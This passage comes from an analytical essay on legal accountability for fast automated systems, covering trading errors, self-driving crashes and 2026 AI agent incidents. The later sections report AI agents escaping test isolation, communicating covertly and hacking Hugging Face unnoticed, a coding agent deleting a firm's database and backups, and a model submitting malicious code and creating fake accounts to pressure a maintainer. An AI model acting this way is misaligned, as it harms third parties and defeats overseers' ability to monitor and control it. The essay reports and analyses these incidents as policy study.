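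Blame experiments also simplify the work of courts. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would go too easy on carmakers when a driver has also made a mistake, and they suggest national safety rules rather than relying on juries. They argue that people's judgements of others in imaginary cases may be more realistic than their predictions of their own behaviour. But participants read a short account of who made which mistake, while jurors may hear weeks of evidence because the two sides disagree about that. Jurors also receive legal instructions and discuss the case. Many disputes never reach a jury, since most lawsuits settle and judges alone decide Delaware's oversight cases.

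Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce a catastrophe: the imaginary crashes killed between one and five pedestrians, and the participants lost nothing. After the two 737 MAX crashes, some blame did reach Boeing's chief executive and directors. The number of deaths may have made people look beyond the pilots, but so may the second crash, the grounding of the aircraft and the internal documents that shareholders obtained. An experimenter can easily add deaths to a story, but would struggle to recreate the years of investigations and lawsuits that followed the crashes.

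## Case records from automated trading and self-driving cars

Fast automated systems were trading on financial markets and driving cars well before AI agents arrived. Regulators, courts and accident investigators have since documented some of their failures in detail, with evidence that no laboratory could produce. Trading failures have mostly cost companies money, while some of the punishment for car crashes has fallen on the person in the driver's seat.

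### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of faulty software. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

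Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that began that morning. The code was for its order router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

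Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers but missed one. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. From 212 small customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

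Knight's staff could have caught the fault earlier. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff noticed a huge position building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held positions from several sources. The risk screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this turned on Power Peg there too. Like Cloudflare's engineers in 2025, they did not know what was wrong. They also had no instructions on when to disconnect the router from the market.

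The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. If the unwanted position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented almost all of the loss.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was under 3% of the loss and about equal to what Knight had lost every 70 seconds. The loss was a much heavier punishment and pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's orders also caused some other investors to trade at worse prices and others at better ones. In its order, the SEC sanctioned only the company.

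### The market access rule

Knight's failure happened more than a year after a rule designed to prevent it had begun to apply. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Its adopting release, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, also covers brokers that let customers trade through their connection. The rule works in five steps:

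1. The broker decides in advance how much credit each customer may use and how much of its own capital it will risk.
2. Software checks every order before it leaves. It must block orders that would exceed those totals, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates.
3. The broker controls these checks itself, with a narrow exception for some customers that are also brokers. A customer in a hurry cannot switch them off.
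4. The broker keeps a written description of the controls and reviews at least once a year whether they work.
5. The chief executive certifies every year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule.

The first two steps set limits in advance, and the last two give regulators someone to question about those limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, explains that the chief executive bases the certificate on periodic tests of the controls.

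The certificate achieved little at Knight. The chief executive signed one in March 2012 that said the company had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the omission was a drafting error he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him, and he knew that staff were still revising the description of the controls. The company's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

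Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011 one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. A chief executive can fairly be asked to explain a decision like this, since it took place over months and nobody had to react in seconds. But the SEC found only that the certificate was defective and did not penalise the man who signed it. The case was the regulator's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

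### Stop functions after the flash crash

American regulators had already seen an automatic stop work in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, share indexes that were already down fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the futures regulator later reported that a mutual fund had been selling $4.1 billion of futures with a program that ignored price and time. The program set its pace by trading volume, so it sold faster as volume rose. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

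After the crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, a remedy that is rarely available outside finance. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was the person who went to court. Prosecutors said his fake orders had contributed to the crash, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. Many researchers doubt that he had much effect on the crash.

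European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders. Firms also need a throttle that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. A person has to decide to use the kill function, so the throttle would probably have helped more at Knight Capital. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

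### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the value into the quantity box, creating an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the software displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" in a second window that showed a total of about $196 billion.

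Citigroup's automatic controls worked better than Knight's, though not well enough:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Order the trader created | $444 billion |
| Blocked before it reached the trading algorithm | $255 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm, to sell over the rest of the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended by further automatic controls | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

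The trader entered the order at 8:56 and cancelled it at 9:10. The algorithm sold gradually, at an average of $100 million a minute, which gave the trader time to notice. The sales still coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people monitoring the trade did little. The usual team had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order because staff were on leave, and that desk did not pass on 284 alerts. A separate risk team's software filtered out all but eight of them. That team emailed the covering desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

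The main control missing from Citigroup's London desk was a firm limit on the total value of a basket of shares, which its New York desk had had since 2013. London only had a limit of $2 billion for each stock in a basket, which the FCA considered too high. The average stock in the mistaken order came to about $1.3 billion, below that limit. A $10 billion limit on the whole basket, over 170 times what the trader intended, would have blocked the entire order.

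The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). According to 11KBW (2024), a set of barristers' chambers, this was the authority's first penalty under its algorithmic trading rules. The two British fines, both on the firm, together exceeded the trading loss, whereas Knight's fine had been a small fraction of its loss.

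### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The job of the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

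The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. It could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, leaving that to Vasquez. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show, and video shows that she looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

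The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Several of Uber's decisions had made the operator's attention more important. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It recorded the operators on camera but rarely reviewed the footage, even though people tend to lose concentration when they supervise a machine that usually works. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and the Volvo systems, and began to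 monitor operators' attention as they drove. Most of these protections had been available before the crash, but Uber had decided not to use them.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime, and no Uber executive faced charges. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

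The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. So the body that examined Uber's management most thoroughly could not impose any consequences on it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, turned on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

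Much of what happened was undisputed before the trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed a visual alert, but McGee was looking at the floor. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed limit of 45 miles an hour for that road. The two sides disagreed about whether this also disabled the automatic braking.

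McGee accepted that he was responsible for watching the road. But Tesla had records of how he used Autopilot. The system had locked him out 23 times in three months for not paying attention, and he often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of it. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was for limited-access highways, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on on roads like this one.

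In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The compensation came to $129 million, according to Expert Institute, which supplies expert witnesses to lawyers. Tesla had to pay only its share:

**$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million**

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $242.57 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

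Tesla has appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in July to support Tesla, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had said the car should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, used a camera to check that they were watching the road, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard and that the last one could make cars brake for nonexistent hazards, causing other collisions.

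The argument about braking is reasonable, but the one about industry custom is weaker. Cadillac had been selling a system since 2017 that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB reported its findings on an earlier death involving Autopilot and recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had about a year and a half to consider that recommendation before the Key Largo crash.

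The punitive damages may be easier to reduce. They are about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, and Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the appeals court applied that limit to Tesla's share, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to $170 million.

### Does the moral crumple zone fit?

Madeleine Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator has little control but absorbs the blame instead of others who had more control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

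The Tempe case clearly fits the second part, since Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges. It fits the first part less well, because she would probably have had time to act if she had been watching, and she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task, removed the backups and seldom checked whether she was doing it. The company should have expected some of its operators to lapse this way sooner or later, and it should have faced more consequences than an undisclosed payment.

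Tesla tried to put all the blame on McGee, who had even more control than Vasquez because he was pressing the accelerator. The jury agreed that he was mostly at fault but still made Tesla pay, though the appeal could change that result. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reads the verdict as a warning that Tesla's "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries.

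The type of proceeding probably explains much of the difference. A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, and the victims' lawyers have good reason to pursue whichever can pay. A prosecutor has to prove a crime against each defendant separately, and it is easier to prove that an operator was watching television than that a particular executive was criminally careless in cutting the number of operators.

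A fully driverless car has no operator to blame. In Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation, to which Waymo is a party.

### Who bore the consequences

| Case | Time people had | Person closest to the error | Company | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 89 minutes of unread emails, then 45 minutes of trading | Technician: no SEC penalty in the order | Lost over $460 million, paid $12 million | Chief executive signed a defective certificate, no penalty in the order |
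| Citigroup, 2022 | 14 minutes | Trader: no penalty in the regulators' notices | Lost $48 million, fined £61.6 million | No penalty in the notices |
| Uber, 2018 | 5.6 seconds after the first detection | Operator: three years' probation | No criminal charge, private settlement | No charges |
| Tesla, 2019 crash | 1.65 seconds after Autopilot shut off | Driver: 67% of the fault, settled earlier | $242.57 million, on appeal | Not defendants |

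No court or regulator punished an executive in these cases. Shareholders bore most of the cost, as they did after Boeing's 737 MAX crashes. The Knight case is the most striking, because the SEC proceeded only against the company even though the rule required the chief executive's personal signature. The records do not show whether any company privately dismissed someone or cut a bonus.

Executives' words can create liability for the company. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California, in which the driver of a Model S on Autopilot died when the car hit a fire engine. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that the plaintiffs could sue over Elon Musk's public statements about it, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

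### Why limits suit trading so well

Speed was one reason trading came to rely on limits set in advance. Another is that a computer can easily check an order, which consists of a stock, a price and a quantity. Software can reject an order for $444 billion without any information about why it was placed. Different orders can also be added up in dollars, so a limit on the total can catch thousands of small mistakes as well as one large one. Orders pass through a broker before they reach the exchange, which gives regulators an obvious place to require the check. If the software blocks a good order by mistake, the usual harm is a missed trade.

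Cars share few of these advantages. Stopping suddenly can cause a crash, and no simple number separates a safe manoeuvre from a dangerous one. The closest equivalent is a restriction on where a car will drive itself, which software can check before it takes control. The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to provide this, among other features.

AI agents fall somewhere between automated trading and self-driving cars. A company can cap how much an agent spends, how many files it deletes and how many messages it sends in an hour. It can also compare the agent's inputs with its outputs, a check that Knight's router lacked. For instance, an agent that received 212 refund requests should not be able to pay 4 million refunds.

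Such limits are much weaker when the harm depends on meaning. A single email can reveal a patient's diagnosis, and a system that only counts emails cannot distinguish it from one about parking. Capping the number of emails would make such leaks less frequent but would not prevent the first one. A company also cannot add up a leaked diagnosis, a false accusation and a bad line of code and compare the total with a threshold. An agent may also act through email, a web browser and a payment system, so a company has to build the single checkpoint that brokers already have. The trading record therefore supports strict limits on agents' countable actions, but it gives much less reason to think that limits could replace supervision of everything else.

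In both fields, limits that people can easily override appear to be poor substitutes for firm ones. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings, and McGee kept getting Autopilot back after it had locked him out. Firm limits also need someone to keep them up to date. When markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, Citigroup had loosened a control that suspended unusual orders, and it then failed to review whether the new setting still made sense.

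### The cases that leave no record

The Knight, Citigroup, Uber and Tesla cases are not a random sample. A broker whose limits stop a bad order in the first second has nothing to report, so the records are weak evidence of how often such limits work. They are also weak evidence of how many companies lack them, because Knight had been breaking the market access rule for over a year before its losses drew the SEC's attention, and other brokers may have had the same gap but been lucky enough to avoid such losses.

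The public record of lawsuits is also incomplete, because confidential settlements leave no finding about who was at fault. California juries cleared Tesla in two Autopilot cases in 2023, so the Florida verdict is not typical of the trials. Since that verdict, Tesla has settled at least four more suits, according to Electrek. Companies are most likely to settle when they expect to lose, so the missing cases may include some of the strongest against them.

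The failures that regulators found were also easy to notice, because share prices jumped or somebody died in the road. An agent that wrongly refuses one small insurance claim in a hundred might keep doing so for years, because each customer sees only one refusal and the company saves money.

All four companies survived and could pay, but Knight nearly failed after losing $460 million. If its router had run for another hour, its creditors and trading partners might have had to absorb much of the losses, and a $12 million penalty would have mattered little.

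## Case records from AI agents in 2026

The trading and driving failures mostly ended in a penalty, a settlement or a verdict. Failures of AI agents are newer, and courts have ruled on very few of them. The best documented one happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI told them to do it or realised they had until about a week after the break-in ended.

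### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to its technical report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, which drove most of the attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got around this isolation and looked for the answers to their test, which they guessed Hugging Face might be storing.

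Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its technical timeline, quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, dates them from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or almost 108 hours:

**388,000 seconds ÷ 17,600 actions ≈ 22 seconds per action**

The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with Redwood Research. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated but had found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, with an average of 25 recovered actions each.

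One action every 22 seconds is slow compared with Knight Capital's router, which made about 1,500 trades a second. Two reviewers at a time, spending 30 seconds on each action, could have kept up with the average rate, but they would have had to know which actions to review. A letter from 15 state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI often runs several fast tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The amount of other activity was probably a bigger problem than the pace of the attack.

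Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. However, the agents downloaded four private code repositories, and one agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. The company could replace the passwords and access keys the agents had stolen, but it could not retrieve any copies people had made of the published data.

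### What OpenAI knew, and when

The table follows OpenAI's report, which the company published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
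| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed | Staff had fixed the weaknesses they had found |
| 9–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody had noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI learned of the attack from this disclosure |
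| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | As a customer, it wanted to know if its own data was safe |
| 19 July | An alert revealed agents misbehaving in OpenAI's systems | Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compared stolen credentials | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | |

OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face more than six days after the last recorded action. An off switch would not have helped OpenAI during the attack, because nobody there knew there was anything to switch off. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the agents itself. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure at the time, which the company describes as a separate chain of events.

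The record begins in May, and the decisions in the last column took hours or days rather than milliseconds. OpenAI's leaders would have a fairly good excuse if it began on 9 July. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is the hardest to defend, because staff had found two days earlier that agents could take over a system they were only supposed to use. Knight Capital did something similar in 2011, when it fixed one faulty system without asking what else might fail. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

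Leaders may not have received those signals. OpenAI writes that the agents' communication and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. If that is right, on-call staff in June knew something important that the people above them did not. A leader can answer for that too, because someone decided what on-call staff had to report and to whom. (For directors, this is close to the question that Delaware's oversight duty raises.)

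OpenAI also had a tool that might have helped. After the attack, it ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. The company had a reason to turn off safeguards that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only alerts a person. Uber's decision to disable the Volvo's emergency braking was similar, though Uber at least had an operator in the car.

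### Demands for an explanation

The attorneys general addressed their letter of 3 August to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that all 15 are Republicans. They told the company to preserve eleven kinds of records, including everything about how it discovered the attack, any recommendations for better safeguards during testing, and any notes that agents left for later versions of themselves. They also told it not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop such tests until it could show that it ran them safely.

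The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI was unaware of the escape but "on notice of the risks". Together, these claims imply that the company should have known. The letter imposes no penalty, but a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter. This is important when nobody watched the event, because the logs and internal messages are the only evidence of what happened. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, which OpenAI is legally required to answer, to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer protection laws.

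Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, wrote to Altman in early September asking for internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions by 1 October (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Hawley accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its report and of giving the outside investigators too little. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account. METR thanked OpenAI for sharing broader datasets, but that does not show how much METR could learn about people's decisions, as opposed to the agents' behaviour.

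By Bovens's definition, OpenAI's report is only information, because the company chose what to put in it. Hawley's letter comes closer to accountability because he asks a named leader for reasons, but a senator's letter carries no consequences by itself.

Florida's attorney general has gone furthest against an individual, suing Altman as well as OpenAI in June, before the attack. On 28 September he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Two days later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the investigation had been going on for months.

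### The lawsuit by LASST

On 29 September a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California state court. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, cites CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. The most detailed description of the complaint is in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a report from a small news site. LASST's argument runs roughly as follows:

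1. California's computer crime law prohibits anyone from knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing such access.
2. The agents knew they had no permission. METR found some whose reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical".
3. OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access, "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".
4. OpenAI cannot escape by saying that the agents acted autonomously, because a California law in force since January 2026 rules out that defence.
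5. Breaking the computer crime law is also an unlawful business practice, and people harmed by such a practice can sue.

The third step is the weakest. LASST claims that OpenAI knew before the attack that hundreds of agents were out of control, a claim reflected in the Law360 headline *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's report partly supports this. It shows that staff knew by 27 June that agents were misusing an internal service, but not that anyone knew agents were entering Hugging Face's systems. Wilful blindness normally means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Restarting the tests looks careless, but carelessness is not enough. The claim would be much stronger if an engineer warned in early July that the agents might attack other companies and someone chose not to investigate, but only the internal records could prove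 that.

The California law on autonomy removes an excuse, but LASST still has to prove every part of its claim, including knowledge.

LASST must also show that it suffered an injury of its own, although the agents never attacked it. It alleges in its complaint that staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. This argument has some chance, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing a policy of the insurer Aetna. OpenAI might reply that briefing people on unsafe technology is what LASST exists to do. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this.

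LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Whitmer hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. The word "knowingly" could make the order rather weak, because OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing and could say the same if it happened again. An order to keep a person or a monitor watching every hacking test would be easier to enforce, since a judge could check compliance before anything went wrong.

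OpenAI calls the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026. The suit names two OpenAI organisations but no executives, so the court would not decide whether any leader was at fault, even if LASST wins.

### Hacking without a hacker

Federal prosecutors have a similar problem with intent. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff knew they had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, but nothing published so far suggests they knew their agents were doing it. Leonard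 Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current law.

The law professor Paul Ohm argued the opposite at a Senate hearing. If one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, Ohm said, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it. A company can be criminally liable in the United States for what an employee does on its behalf, but here 700 agents did the same work, and a prosecutor has nobody's guilty intent to rely on. Ohm's substitution assumes that an agent's reasoning counts as a company's knowledge, which is the point in dispute. Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent would avoid the question, but judges may be reluctant to apply it in a criminal case, where they usually read unclear laws in the defendant's favour.

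Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues that the gap closes as incidents recur. Only the company that had the first such incident can say it did not know this could happen, and it can't say so after the second, third or fourth. This argument has some merit. Like the executive whose agent wrongly cancels one insurance policy in a million, a company that keeps running risky tests can expect a break-in eventually. But it would not know whose computer the agents would enter, so recklessness would be easier to prove than the knowledge that prosecutors need. A company that fixed the cause after each incident could also say that the old risk no longer applied.

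Weil, whose proposals on punitive damages are discussed above, has suggested that perhaps nobody is liable for the attack under current law. That may be right about the hacking statute, but it seems too pessimistic about negligence, at least on fault. Hugging Face could easily point to a reasonable precaution that OpenAI should have taken, which was to keep the tests off after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing. Recovering its losses would be harder, because American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial harm caused by carelessness. Contracts between the two companies could also affect the outcome.

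FTC chair Andrew Ferguson thinks existing law applies to a company whose agents cause harm. In the opinion piece *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan similarly concludes that consumer protection law covers what autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking law may not. This is because the FTC does not have to prove intent. It can act against an unfair practice that causes consumers substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid.

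Ferguson was more cautious in 2024, when, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to penalising a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. The two positions are consistent, because OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no customer was using them.

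The FTC would face difficulties of its own. The main victim was a company, and the known loss of personal data is small, so substantial injury to consumers might be hard to show. The agency also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It can obtain an order and then fine the company for breaking it. Still, such an order could require specific safeguards and regular reports, which would suit a fast system better than a prohibition on doing something knowingly. (Lawmakers have also responded to the attack with bills of their own.)

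So the accountability gap exists in criminal law but is much narrower outside it. On the civil side, the main thing missing is a plaintiff with a large loss and a reason to sue.

### Evidence no court has tested

The victim, the operator and outside investigators all published accounts of the Hugging Face attack within seven weeks, which is unusually fast. The dates are probably reliable, because two companies recorded them separately and their records match. The statements about what people knew are less reliable, because they come from OpenAI, which had lawyers working on its response and good reason to choose its words carefully. The passage about leaders who did not see the significance of the agents' communication refers only to those responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, and does not mention Altman, the board or the managers in charge of the tests.

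LASST's complaint is not independent confirmation, because it draws heavily on the reports by OpenAI and METR. Nobody has yet questioned OpenAI's staff under oath in public. A trial could show that leaders knew more than the company has disclosed, or that the warnings were less clear in June than they look now. Warnings are easy to recognise in hindsight, especially in a list that contains only warnings, but OpenAI's security team may have dealt with hundreds of harmless alerts in the same weeks.

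The attack is also a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Hugging Face noticed it because it had AI tools searching its security logs, and a smaller company might have missed it. LASST's complaint lists other incidents that became known only later, including access to Australian government websites and a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Lotz refers to reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of bad behaviour by agents. Nobody can turn that figure into a rate without knowing how many of the cases were serious and how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

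### A deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and took about nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS could not undo the deletion on its own and depended on its hosting provider for any recovery.

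No supervisor could have stepped in within nine seconds, but PocketOS and its suppliers could have prevented the loss beforehand. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy somewhere the agent could not reach. Its hosting provider could have delayed the deletion or stored the backups separately, and the maker of the coding tool could have blocked destructive commands. Any one of these advance limits might have been enough. The case shows how quickly a firm's ordinary mistake can become irreversible. It is weaker evidence about who was to blame, because most of the public information comes from Crane, who had given the agent access as the firm's leader and had the most reason to blame its suppliers.

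PocketOS also had nobody above it to demand an explanation. When a company's agent damages the company, its customers can complain or leave and its investors can ask questions, but a regulator may never hear about the damage.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents did things nobody intended during tests. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. It says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

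When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. An instruction or a warning is therefore a poor substitute for a limit that the model cannot override. The incident also divides responsibility in a way the OpenAI case does not. Anthropic built the model, but the institute, a government body whose purpose is to make AI safer, decided to connect it to the internet with its safeguards off. If the code had done damage, the leaders of both organisations would have had to explain their decisions, and the victim might have had to sue the institute.

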